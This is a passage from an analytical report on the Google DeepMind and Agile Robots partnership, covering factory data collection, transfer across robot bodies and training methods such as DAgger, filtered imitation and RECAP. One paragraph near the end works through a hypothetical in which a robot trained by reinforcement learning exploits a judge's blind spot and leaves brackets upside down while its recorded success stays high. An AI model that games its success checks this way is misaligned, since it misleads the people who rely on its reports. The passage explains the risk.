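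DeepMind tested its compact VLA on the Dexmate robot in July 2026. As DeepMind increased the hours of data per task, the model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, while the previous version's rose only from 13.3% to 33.3%. DeepMind can thus get large improvements at a station by improving the general model, without collecting more data there.

### Simulation, human video and collection sites

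Some ways of getting examples are cheaper than collecting factory data. Simulation costs the least per attempt, and DeepMind relies on it heavily for testing. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that more than 90% of the test runs during the development of version 1.5 took place in simulation. Simulated tests ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots, so researchers could drop weak versions early, but they still needed real robots to determine how good a model was. DeepMind doesn't list simulated recordings among the training data for that version.

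In an earlier test, the first ER model performed worse on a real robot than in simulation. The model had to make a two-armed robot pass a banana from one hand to the other. Given ten examples to follow, it succeeded in 96% of 50 simulated trials and 70% of ten real ones. Without examples, it succeeded 54% of the time in simulation and 30% on the real robot. DeepMind attributed the difference to imperfect calibration and other noise in the real world. Ten real trials are too few for a precise success rate, but the rate dropped both with and without examples.

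For factory work, the larger problem is that a simulator contains only the faults that somebody has programmed into it. Brackets stick together in simulation only if an engineer has modeled the oil on them reasonably well. Simulation can produce thousands of variations of a known fault, with different bins, angles and lighting, but somebody has to discover the fault first.

Video of people working is plentiful and shows the right tasks in the right places, but it lacks most of what a VLA needs to learn movements, such as joint positions, force readings and robot commands. A human hand can also grip a bracket in ways that a two-fingered gripper can't. DeepMind included public internet video in the training data for version 1.5 but has not published how much that video improved the robot's movements.

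Hand-held grippers offer a compromise. In the 2024 study, people carried a robot-style gripper to different places and did the tasks with it while it tracked its own motion. About 90% of the recordings were usable. A factory worker could fill kits this way without a robot in the building, though probably more slowly than by hand. The tracking has trouble where surfaces lack visual texture, which could be a problem around bare metal and plain plastic bins. Because a person makes every movement, the recordings contain none of the model's own mistakes.

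The most direct alternative to collecting data in customers' factories is a site built for the purpose. In July 2026, a little over three months after the Agile Robots announcement, Apptronik opened a 90,000-square-foot (8,400-square-metre) "Robot Park" in Austin, Texas, to gather real-world training data with DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot 'Robot Park'*). DeepMind has not published a comparison of how much a model gains from an hour there and from an hour in a customer's factory.

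Judging by the evidence about variety, the collection site should provide better data than the factory for most ordinary training. Its staff can change the parts, bins and lighting several times a day, and a robot can drop things without interrupting production. A manufacturer wants to keep its line unchanged for as long as possible and usually tries to remove the cause of a rare fault as soon as someone finds it.

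## Does data from one maker's robots improve a model that runs on others?

DeepMind wants one model that can run on many makers' robots, but recordings from Agile Robots' factories would come from that company's own arms, hands and sensors. If what a model learns on a Diana 7 arm also helps it control Apptronik's humanoid, the recordings would be useful for every robot that runs Gemini. Otherwise, they would mainly improve the model for Agile Robots' machines.

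In DeepMind's own experiments, training on data from several robots improved each robot's performance, even on tasks recorded only on another robot. Most of those tasks were simple, such as hanging a roll of tape on a hook. DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable result for precise assembly.

### What can carry over

A VLA outputs numbers that control the robot's joints, and the same numbers produce different movements on different robots. One number can close a two-fingered gripper, but the five-fingered hand that Parada showed on Apptronik's Apollo 2 in July 2026 can move in 22 independent ways. The camera images differ too, because makers mount cameras in different places and the robot's own arm is often in view. Even a different gripper or a repositioned wrist camera can make a model that worked well before fail.

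Some knowledge depends much less on the robot's body. For example, two brackets stuck together look much the same to any robot's camera. The ER model doesn't control the joints, so it should be able to learn from a recording of the stuck brackets whichever robot made it.

That could be a large part of the benefit. DeepMind ran its 1.5 models together on eight long tasks, using ALOHA and two-armed Franka robots, and 22% of the steps failed. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes 9 percentage points of that to bad plans or instructions, 4 to misjudging when a step was over, and only the remaining 9 to the VLA's movements.

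DeepMind has already tested its ER model on a benchmark it built from examples that early testers at outside companies supplied from their own applications. Agile Robots was an early tester, but DeepMind did not say which testers contributed.

### The Gemini Robotics 1.5 experiments

To find out whether movements carry over as well, DeepMind trained its 1.5 VLA in three ways:

- on recordings from one robot only
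- on recordings from ALOHA, the two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid together
- on the recordings from all three robots, using a new architecture and training recipe called Motion Transfer

Motion Transfer is meant to help the model recognize what a movement has in common across different robot bodies. DeepMind credits it with "aligning the different embodiments" but has not explained how the alignment works, so other laboratories can't easily check or copy the method.

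The researchers first tested all three versions on a general benchmark, with changes such as new backgrounds, reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects. Adding the other robots' recordings generally improved the results, and Motion Transfer improved them further.

They then gave each robot tasks that only another robot's recordings covered:

| Robot under test | Source of the recordings | Tasks | Examples |
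|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Franka | 10 | Hanging a timing belt on a hook, unplugging a power cable |
| Franka | ALOHA or Apollo | 11 | Opening a drawer by its knob, putting socks in a bag |
| Apollo | ALOHA | 7 | Pushing a door to one side, wiping a pear with a towel |

Many of these tasks needed movements that the robot's own data lacked. For example, nearly all of ALOHA's recordings showed work on a tabletop, while the Franka had also worked with tools hanging on a vertical panel. A model trained only on ALOHA data had hardly any examples of reaching up to a hook.

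Models trained on one robot's data did poorly on this test, while the model trained on all the data with Motion Transfer did much better. DeepMind presented the scores in bar charts and described the gain in the text only as "significantly better performance".

The charts include success rates as well as progress scores, which give a lot of credit for unfinished tasks. In the tape task, a robot earned 0.2 for grasping the roll, 0.8 for carrying it towards the hook and 0.9 for trying to hang it, so it could average 0.9 without ever hanging a roll. DeepMind added the success rates to show that the robots finished some of the tasks.

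Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement of the model that tasks shown only to ALOHA 2 "also just work" on Apollo and the Franka, "and vice versa". But the published tests cover only four of the six possible directions of transfer between the three robots. They leave out transfer from the Franka to Apollo, which is the closest match to Agile Robots using data from its arms to improve its humanoid.

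The tests also include unplugging cables but not plugging them in. DeepMind had the Franka insert power and network connectors and fit belts onto pulleys, which is much closer to assembly work. But it did not test whether another robot could learn those skills from the Franka's recordings.

Adapting movements was also the model's weakest area in general testing. On DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the model scores 0.83 on familiar tasks but 0.54 when it has to adapt a learned movement or produce a new one. It will often have to do this on a robot with a different reach or hand.

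### Why the three robots benefited differently

Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' recordings. A robot with few recordings has few examples to learn from, so even a rough one from a different robot can help. Motion Transfer added less for Apollo, and DeepMind suggests that Apollo, a humanoid, may be too different from the other two robots for the alignment to work well.

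ALOHA already had a large dataset, and adding other robots' recordings alone helped it less. Motion Transfer made those recordings more useful. The Franka, which had a moderate amount of data, benefited from both the extra recordings and Motion Transfer.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of data quantity and robot shape, because Apollo had both the least data and the most unusual body. *PointPilot* (2026) tests the effect of the body more directly. It moved from a simulated ALOHA robot to two other arms, ARX and Piper, without further training, and ran 100 trials of each task.

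X-VLA, an existing model the researchers used for comparison, lost 11.4 percentage points on ARX and 64.7 on Piper, which looks less like ALOHA than ARX does. The researchers' own model lost 10.4 points on ARX and 16.6 on Piper. It predicts how the object should move in three dimensions, and separate control software works out how each arm can produce that motion.

A drop of almost 65 points shows how badly transfer can fail between robots that do the same job, though two simulated arms are too few to establish a rule. The smaller drop suggests that a factory recording could help other makers' robots more if the model learned how the bracket moved and each robot's own controller handled the joint movements. DeepMind has not said whether Gemini does anything similar.

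The Agile ONE is probably in much the same position as Apollo in 2025, with little data of its own and a complicated body. If so, Agile Robots would benefit first from sharing, because its humanoid would start with skills learned from other machines. DeepMind already has large datasets, so it would depend more on Motion Transfer to benefit much from Agile Robots' recordings.

### Adapting to a new robot with a little data

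Developers usually record some examples on a new robot. DeepMind did this when it adapted the first Gemini Robotics VLA from ALOHA 2 to a two-armed Franka. *Gemini Robotics* reports that the adapted model averaged 63% success. On familiar versions of the tasks, it matched or slightly outperformed a model trained on a single task. Its lead was substantial when the researchers changed the scene, the starting positions or the shapes of the objects, so the ALOHA data helped the Franka most when conditions changed.

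The compact VLA that DeepMind released in July 2026, On-Device 2, also uses Motion Transfer. Google DeepMind compared it with the previous version on two unfamiliar robots, the SO101 and the Dexmate:

| Robot | Model | Success with the least data per task | Success with the most data per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
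| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

DeepMind does not give the number of attempts. All eight percentages would fit 45 attempts each, with the best result, 75.6%, being 34 successes. If that guess is right, the true success rate for that result could plausibly be between about 61% and 86%. The difference between the two versions is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

A new robot may need little data of its own. Parada says fewer than 200 examples are typically needed, and the newer model got far more out of the same amount of data than the older one. If general models keep improving at this rate, Agile Robots may be able to start using a new arm or hand after a few days of recording.

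The other reading is that most of the data a factory needs must still be collected after those examples. Suppose a robot fails 24.4% of the time after 200 examples and a factory wants no more than one failure in 1,000. If each doubling of the data halved the failure rate, the robot would need about 49,000 examples. If each doubling removed only a third of the failures, it would need about 2.4 million. Neither rate comes from an experiment, but the gap between the two totals shows how hard it is to predict the data needed from the failure rate at 200 examples.

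A teleoperator who makes one usable recording a minute, for 800 hours a year, would need about a year to record 49,000 examples. Recording 2.4 million would take 50 people a year. A fleet of 100 factory robots with ten-second cycles, each working 16 hours a day, could make that many attempts in a little over four days, though most would be near copies of each other.

On the second reading, DeepMind has a stronger reason to want factory data, but that data is harder to share. The final improvements may depend on how a particular robot's gripper flexes or where its camera sits. A model that learned those details would help Agile Robots' customers but might make little difference to Apptronik's.

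These results are also a poor guide to humanoid hands. DeepMind says On-Device 2 has limited ability to control robots with many independent joints, and it evaluated the model mainly on standing, two-armed robots. Its larger VLAs can control such hands, but DeepMind has not published a similar data comparison for them.

### The Franka connection

The Franka arm is the only robot that clearly appears in both DeepMind's laboratory work and Agile Robots' product range. Agile Robots (2023) announced in November 2023 that it was taking over the business of Franka Emika, an insolvent Munich robot maker with about 100 employees. According to *Franka Emika renames to Franka Robotics GmbH* (Odeh, 2023), the company became Franka Robotics later that month. *Ready for shipment* (Odeh, 2024) reported that by March 2024 Agile Robots was building the arms at its own plant in Kaufbeuren.

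DeepMind still uses Franka arms for research. In July 2026, Parada showed Gemini Robotics 2 packing objects tightly with a two-armed Franka Duo.

A model trained on those arms should therefore need fairly little adaptation to run a Franka in a factory. The gripper, cameras and surroundings might change, but the training data would already cover the arm itself. DeepMind could also reproduce a factory problem on its own bench with nearly the same hardware.

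Many Franka arms are in laboratories, while Agile Robots sells its Diana and Thor arms for production work. But the Diana 7, like the Franka arm, senses force and has seven joints, so transfer from the Franka may be relatively easy. Neither partner has published a test of this transfer. Owning Franka Robotics doesn't obviously give Agile Robots any claim on DeepMind's recordings, since DeepMind may just be a customer.

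### DeepMind's other robot partners

Apptronik has the best-documented data relationship with DeepMind. Recordings from its Apollo robot went into a model that DeepMind tested on the Franka, an arm from Agile Robots' group, and some of the Franka's transfer tasks relied on those recordings. The companies have since tried Apollo 2 on Mercedes-Benz production lines, and Apptronik's Robot Park in Texas exists partly to collect training data with DeepMind.

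Boston Dynamics announced its partnership with Google DeepMind in January 2026, eleven weeks before Agile Robots did. It plans to put Gemini Robotics models into its Atlas humanoid, with the car industry as the first market, and to conduct joint research at both companies (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on Atlas's behavior, said the company wanted a partner to help it "establish new kinds of visual-language-action models". The announcement does not mention sharing data.

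Hyundai Motor Group is Boston Dynamics' majority shareholder, so the robot maker and a likely customer belong to the same group. That could make it easier to collect data inside a car plant, but it could also make Hyundai less willing to let the results improve robots that work for other carmakers.

Agile Robots was more explicit about data than Boston Dynamics was. In the trade press, Automation World's *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026) describes the partnership as focused on capturing operating data to improve DeepMind's models. That goes a little further than the press release, which presents data collection as one step among several.

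### Who gains from a shared model

DeepMind has the most to gain if data transfers well between robots. It could combine data from Apollo, Atlas and Agile Robots' machines, then offer the improved model to all three makers. Each new partner would add data from different robot bodies and workplaces, and DeepMind would depend less on any one partner.

For Agile Robots, the benefit depends on how much it contributes compared with the others. Suppose it adds 4,000 useful hours a year to a shared pool, as in the earlier estimate for 100 robots, and three other makers add 1,000 hours each. Suppose also that an hour from another maker's robot is worth a quarter as much as an hour from one's own:

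- Agile Robots: 4,000 + 3,000 ÷ 4 = 4,750 effective hours, a gain of 19%
- each other maker: 1,000 + 6,000 ÷ 4 = 2,500 effective hours, a gain of 150%

Better transfer would help everyone, but smaller contributors would gain more. If an hour of data from other makers' robots were as useful to a maker as an hour from its own, all four would effectively have 7,000 hours, and Agile Robots would lose its data advantage.

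For now, Agile Robots probably gets more from the data pool than it puts in, because it may have very few robots running Gemini, while Apptronik has a dedicated collection site. That makes the deal look good for Agile Robots in its early years. It would become a problem later if the company's factory fleet grew large and its competitors could license a model that the fleet had improved.

Agile Robots could protect itself by having DeepMind use the factory data only in a version of the model post-trained for Agile Robots' machines, or by getting a head start before DeepMind adds the data to the general model. It could also hold back its most valuable recordings for the models it trains itself. The partners haven't disclosed whether their contract allows any of this.

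Even if competitors used the same model, Agile Robots would still be set apart by its force-sensing hardware and its experience installing production lines. But a manufacturer choosing between two humanoids will care a great deal about how often each one drops a part, and a shared model would tend to narrow the difference between them.

Factory owners may object to sharing data before the robot makers do. Audi is testing Agile Robots' systems, Mercedes-Benz has tried Apollo, and Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics. If all three carmakers supplied data to the same Gemini model, each would be helping to automate its competitors' plants, unless its contract or the law prevented that use.

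## How does a model learn from robots at work?

Agile Robots and Google DeepMind have not disclosed how they train a model on factory data, so methods published elsewhere are the best guide to how they might do it. A model can copy the robots' successful attempts or the corrections people make when they step in. It can also learn which of a robot's own movements helped and make those more likely. Some groups combine all three methods, and DeepMind has also published research on robots that improve through practice.

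### One failed pick

Suppose the ER model sends the VLA an instruction to take a bracket from the left-hand bin. The gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and the bracket tilts. The robot lets go and grips again, but lifts the bracket before its hold is firm and drops it on the floor.

While a robot attempts a task, its computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that trained one model on up to 96 robots at once. Each robot keeps its recording on site until an operator has marked the attempt as a success or a failure, then sends the whole recording to the training servers. For a phone-packaging task, each recording is 1.58 gigabytes and each robot sends one about every four minutes, so 96 robots send about 5 gigabits a second. The project had a 30-gigabit link, but many factories would struggle to spare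 that much capacity.

A worker, a production-line check or the ER model can judge the outcome, but each gives only one verdict for the whole attempt. If a robot grips badly, sensibly tries a second grip and then lifts too early, the verdict is failure, with no indication of which steps were good or bad.

Software or an engineer then decides whether to keep the recording. The decision is easy when the robot has dropped a bracket, for example. The recording needs labels for the start and end of the attempt and for any period when a person controlled the robot. Some methods also score each movement.

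Training adjusts the model's parameters so that certain movements become more likely when the cameras show a similar scene. If the model copied this whole attempt, it would learn to drop brackets, so the developers need another way to use the failure.

Once the new version passes its tests, it goes back to the robots. The next time a bracket tilts, the robot should let go, grip it again and wait for a firm hold before lifting. The robot records whether it does this, and the loop starts again.

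### Why copying demonstrations is fragile

The simplest way to train a VLA is to have it copy demonstrations. For each moment in a recording, the model learns to output the movement the person made. This works well while the robot stays in situations people recorded, but a small error can leave it facing something unfamiliar, such as a tilted bracket. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong too.

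Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. In their worst case:

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

- T is the number of decisions in the task.
- J is the expected total cost of the task. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version a mistake costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing.
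- ε is how often the robot's choice differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert gets into.

The square appears because a longer task leads to more mistakes, roughly Tε of them, and each mistake can spoil up to T decisions.

The picture improves if an expert labels the situations that the robot itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers first train a model on demonstrations and let it run. The expert then goes through the situations it reached and gives the right action for each, the developers add those answers to the original data, and they train again on everything. After enough rounds, the bound is roughly:

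J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself encounters, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the task.

The table gives the expected number of mistakes per attempt for a robot that errs once in 1,000 decisions, assuming an expert could recover from any error with a penalty of 3 mistakes. The third column is for a robot that gets everything wrong after its first error.

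| Decisions in the task | Bound for copying, T²ε | Robot that never recovers | Bound with expert labels, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.6 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes of the robot that never recovers, but only doubles the upper bound on mistakes for DAgger, which uses expert labels. The comparison slightly favors DAgger because it assumes an error rate of one in 1,000 for both, and that rate is harder to reach in the messy situations a robot creates than in the tidy ones an expert creates.

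DAgger also can't help much with an error that nobody can undo. Ross and colleagues point out that u can be as large as T, in which case DAgger's advantage disappears. A robot can straighten a tilted bracket, but it may not be able to reach one that has fallen on the floor, so the model has to learn not to drop it.

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and error can grow more slowly in real tasks. For example, the sides of a bin may push a misplaced gripper back towards the bracket. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) has reopened the theoretical question of how large the gap is between plain copying and DAgger. But the practical case for on-policy data doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

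### Imitating only the successes

The least complicated way to use deployment data is to throw away the failures and train the model to copy the rest. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, call this filtered supervised fine-tuning. Training minimizes:

L = −average of [w × log π(a | s, c)]

In this formula, π(a | s, c) is the probability that the model assigns to movement a in situation s when the task is c. The weight w is 1 if the attempt went well enough and 0 otherwise. If every w is 1, the formula describes ordinary copying.

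It may seem odd that a model can improve by copying itself, but the filter changes the mix of behavior. Suppose the robot grips half of its brackets by the edge, which works 90% of the time, and half by the middle, which works 60% of the time. It succeeds on 75% of picks overall. Edge grips make up 60% of those successes, so a model that copies only the successes will use the edge grip 60% of the time:

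| Round of training | Share of edge grips | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 3 | 77% | 83% |

The gains shrink as the robot uses the edge grip more often. Success can never exceed 90%, because filtering can only select from grips the robot already uses, and none of them is better than the edge grip.

The filter also keeps or discards whole attempts, so it can't separate good moves from bad ones. If the robot fumbles a bracket twice and then delivers it, the attempt counts as a success and the model copies the fumbles too. In the failed pick, letting go of the tilted bracket was a good move, but the filter discards it with the rest of the attempt. At a 96% success rate, the filter removes only one attempt in 25, so the remaining data looks much like what the model already does.

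*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses failed attempts to search for successful ones that passed through a similar situation, and its training method never copies the failures themselves. The system takes up to three seconds of a failed recording, stopping a third of a second before the end to leave out the aftermath. It then compares the images and joint positions in that clip with successful recordings from the whole fleet, allowing for differences in the robots' speed. It typically picks the ten closest matches and adds a second before and after each.

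Training then returns to those stretches more often. Each short sequence of movements in the successful recordings has a priority, which the system updates after a search:

new priority = ρ × old priority + overlap with the retrieved stretches

The overlap is 1 for each retrieved stretch that contains the whole sequence, and less if the stretch contains only part of it. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older searches. Without this reduction, a sequence that starts at priority 1 and turns up in four searches reaches 5, so the model trains on it five times as often as on one that never turned up.

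For the dropped bracket, another robot may already have recorded a solution. If a robot at a different station once tilted a bracket, gripped it again and delivered it, the search should find that recording. *Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a proof that a small enough training step of this kind beats copying all successes equally, provided that the search favors the stages where the robot fails most. But if no robot in the fleet has ever separated two brackets stuck together with oil, the closest matches will be ordinary picks. Copying those more often won't help, so someone has to show the robots how to separate the brackets.

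### Learning from interventions

When the bracket tilts, an operator watching the robot can take control, open the gripper, move it a centimetre to the right and grip again. The recording then pairs images of a tilted bracket with a skilled person's response, which the demonstrations lacked.

This is a practical form of DAgger. In the original method, the expert labels every situation the robot reaches. That is reasonable in the racing game that Ross and colleagues used as a test, but few people could look at a photograph of a robot arm and write down the right angles for seven joints. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the operator decides when to take over and then demonstrates the right movements.

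The developers still have to decide which parts of the recording the model should copy. The operator's movements are the obvious choice. The robot's movements in the seconds before the takeover caused the trouble, but a simple filter that keeps every successful attempt would keep them too if the attempt succeeded in the end. A careful developer cuts them out or marks them as poor.

How the person helps also affects what the model can learn. A worker on the line may find it quicker to reach into the bin and put the bracket in the tray by hand. This keeps production moving, but the recording then shows only that the robot needed help, with no robot movement for the model to copy. A company that wants corrections as training data has to give someone remote control of the robot and enough time to use it.

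Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, has used interventions extensively. In the company's paper *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts don't do it consistently. They found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot things it would not have tried, but poorly suited to finer adjustments, such as to overall speed. For example, an operator can correct a tilted bracket but is unlikely to take over just because the robot reached for it half a second too slowly.

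Labor is the other limit, because a larger fleet needs more operators. As the robots improve, those operators spend more of the day watching robots work without problems. This is the main reason to want a method that can learn from the robot's own attempts, including the bad ones.

### Reinforcement learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a score called a reward and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. This is difficult in a factory because the score arrives at the end of an attempt. A failed pick may contain dozens of movements, and training has to identify which ones caused the failure. RECAP, the method behind π∗0.6, does this in three stages.

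Learning begins with a reward simple enough for almost any task. The robot loses 1 point at every step except the last, when it loses nothing if the attempt succeeded and a large number of points, C, if it failed. It therefore scores best by succeeding quickly.

The next stage trains a second model, the value function. It looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts the total reward from that moment to the end of the attempt:

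V(t) = expected value of [r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. While an attempt is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps left, so −40 means about 40 more steps. V drops sharply if the attempt looks likely to fail. Amin and colleagues train the value function on all the recordings for the task, including failures. It predicts a spread of possible totals, and they take the average.

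From the value function, RECAP calculates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse things turned out than the value function had expected:

A(t) = r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V(t+N) − V(t)

The first terms are the rewards over the next N steps. If the robot makes exactly the expected progress in those steps, the advantage is zero. The failed pick might look like this in blocks of ten steps, each block costing 10 points. The values are invented for illustration:

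| What the robot does | V before | V after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches into the bin and lines up | −50 | −38 | −10 − 38 + 50 = +2 |
| Closes the gripper off center, tilting the bracket | −38 | −70 | −10 − 70 + 38 = −42 |
| Lets go and grips again | −70 | −45 | −10 − 45 + 70 = +15 |
| Lifts too early and drops the bracket | −45 | −300 | −10 − 300 + 45 = −265 |

Although the attempt failed, RECAP can keep the second grip as a good example and mark the early lift as a bad one, which filtered imitation can't do.

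The last stage trains the VLA itself. Amin and colleagues turn each advantage into a yes-or-no label, I, which is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for that task. They add the label to the VLA's input as a few words of text. The VLA then learns from all the recordings by minimizing:

average of [−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α × log π(a | I, o, ℓ)]

In this formula, o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, and α sets how much weight the labeled version gets. The model learns from the first term what robots and people have done in this situation, and from the second what they did when the result was good and when it was bad. In practice, the researchers get the same effect by randomly leaving out the label.

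On the job, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that led to better results than expected. Suppose the robot has regripped tilted brackets 20% of the time and lifted them anyway 80% of the time, but 70% of the positively labeled movements in that situation were regrips. Given the positive label, the robot will regrip 70% of the time.

A setting called β can push this further:

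improved π(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π(a | o, ℓ) × [π(a | positive, o, ℓ) ÷ π(a | o, ℓ)]^β

When β is 1, the model follows the positive examples as they are. Raising β to 2 would make the robot in this example regrip about 96% of the time. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can produce aggressive movements, and they mostly rely on the threshold instead.

RECAP still needs people. The researchers include human corrections and always label them positive, assuming that an expert's corrections are good. People also judge whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene afterwards. For box assembly, one of the test tasks and a real factory job, each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human interventions.

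A batch of that size is enough to address common problems but would probably miss the rare ones. A value function trained without examples of two brackets stuck together has little basis for scoring the robot's response to them.

After each round, the researchers go back to the original pretrained model and train it again on all the data for the task, instead of continuing from the latest version. They found that this helps keep the model from drifting over several rounds. This approach would also suit a factory, where a bad batch of data could otherwise affect every later version.

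### Training on a whole fleet

RECAP trains a specialist for each task, but Agile Robots and DeepMind presumably want one model that improves across many factories. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to that with 16 two-armed AGIBOT robots. The robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and packing shoes, and the researchers pooled all their recordings to train a single VLA.

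Wang and colleagues use a critic, a model that scores a movement in a given situation and can also indicate how a small change to the movement would alter the score. For the tilted bracket, it might show that closing the gripper slightly further to the right would have been better, even if the robot never tried it. Training can then adjust the robot's movements in that direction, although the critic's estimates become less reliable the further a movement is from those that robots have actually made.

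The method treats interventions differently from RECAP. When an operator takes over, the system stores the operator's movements like any others and rates them by the outcome of the attempt. This avoids assuming that every correction was right, but a good correction may get little credit if something unrelated goes wrong later.

The model trains while the robots work, and the robots receive a new version after every 50 training steps. This suits a four-hour experiment, but a manufacturer is unlikely to accept a model that changes several times during a shift, because nobody would have time to test each version. A factory system would more likely collect data for days or weeks, train the model once, and release the update after testing.

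Training a shared VLA heavily on brackets can cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at connectors because the same parameters control both tasks. Wang and colleagues limit this by freezing the part of the VLA that interprets images and language during this stage and updating only the part that generates movements. They also mix earlier recordings into the training data.

On the MolmoSpaces benchmark, Korniak and colleagues found that methods with a critic preserved existing skills and carried over to new tasks much better than filtered imitation did, as long as the training covered a wide enough range of tasks. That would give Agile Robots another reason to spread its Gemini robots across many different jobs.

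### DeepMind's research on practice

DeepMind developed a way for robots to improve by practice well before its partnership with Agile Robots. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues published the method in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* in September 2025, but they had finished the project at DeepMind in April 2024, almost a year before the first Gemini Robotics release.

They first train a model on demonstrations to do two things: to choose the next movement, and to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. If d is that prediction, the reward for a movement is the number of steps it appears to have saved:

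reward = d(before) − d(after)

If the prediction falls from 30 to 28, the robot earns 2 points. If the robot then drops the part and the prediction jumps to 60, it loses 32 points. The system declares success when the prediction is very small. The robots then practice on their own, and training makes them more likely to repeat movements that lead to greater progress. One person can watch several robots and stop any that get stuck.

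In one recording, an ALOHA robot was inserting a peg into a socket when the socket began to slip out of its left gripper. The model's estimate of the remaining time changed at once, although the slip was barely visible from one wrist camera and not visible from the other cameras.

This resembles RECAP's value function, and both methods reward speed as well as success. The main difference is that Ghasemipour and colleagues discard their recordings after each round and collect new ones with the updated model, which makes training more stable, while RECAP reuses all its data. Factory data is slow to collect, so a method that can reuse it seems the better fit.

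DeepMind doesn't appear to have said whether any Gemini Robotics model learned this way. When Parada introduced Gemini Robotics 2, she described robots that correct themselves if a step fails, but a robot can retry a step without its model learning from the attempt.

### When the success label is wrong

Every method that learns from the robot's own attempts depends on knowing which ones worked. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from their own experience, identifies a reliable check on success as essential. In simulation the check can be exact, because the simulator tracks the position of every object. On real robots, RECAP and the 96-robot project both relied on people to judge success. In a factory, an ER model might do this instead.

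Google says ER 2 can judge from raw video whether a task succeeded, while its predecessor used still images. Google also says ER 2 can catch slips, spills and misalignments during a task. Other developers are building models specifically to evaluate robots' work, such as the open vision-language model in *RoboJev* (2026).

Judging progress is harder than judging the result. Google tested whether ER 2 could place each frame of a video in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of the errors may be near misses, but even a correct answer is coarse, since each band covers two seconds of a ten-second pick and the gripper may need less than one second to close in the wrong place. An ER model at this level could help label whole attempts but would be a poor substitute for a value function trained on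 the task.

Timing errors are also a problem. ER 2 misjudges the time of an event by 0.96 seconds on average, or about 29 frames at 30 frames a second. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* leaves a margin of only ten frames before the recorded end of a failed attempt. If the ER model marked the end a second late, the system would search for attempts that showed a bracket lying on the floor.

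Wrong verdicts affect the training methods unequally. Suppose a judge is wrong 5% of the time, about successes and failures alike:

| Robot's true success rate | Wrong labels among recorded successes | Wrong labels among recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2% | 56% |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 98% |

Almost all recorded successes are real, because the robot fails too rarely for many failures to be mislabeled as successes. Filtered imitation therefore works even with a mediocre judge, and loses only some good examples. But the recorded failures become nearly useless as the robot improves. At a 99.9% success rate, almost every recorded failure is a good pick that the judge mislabeled, so a method that learns from failures would learn mostly from these errors. People or production-line checks would have to confirm the failures first, which is feasible when there are only a few hundred in 10,000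 attempts.

That calculation assumes random errors, but consistent errors are worse. Suppose the judge always accepts brackets that lie upside down in the tray, and the robot places 2% of brackets that way. Filtered imitation will keep those attempts and copy them. Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. If turning a bracket over takes an extra second and the reward penalizes every step, the robot will learn to leave brackets upside down more and more often, while its recorded success rate stays high.

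A frozen judge, such as the one Ghasemipour and colleagues use, does not change along with the robot, but it also keeps any blind spot it started with. The production line's own checks could expose the mistake, but someone would still have to correct the labels and train again, ideally before the new version reaches other plants.

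## Has learning from deployed robots made them more reliable?

In published experiments, training robots on their own attempts has often cut their failure rate by half or more. Most of those robots worked in laboratories, where people reset the scene and judged each attempt, and some of the training made the robots worse. Agile Robots and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published results from training on data from their own deployed robots, so the closest evidence comes from other robots.

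Researchers could isolate the effect of deployment data by training one copy of a model on 1,000 hours of its own commercial deployment and another on 1,000 hours of new demonstrations, then comparing them at a site new to both. Nobody seems to have done this, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from deployment and how much from having more data.

### Google's waste-sorting robots

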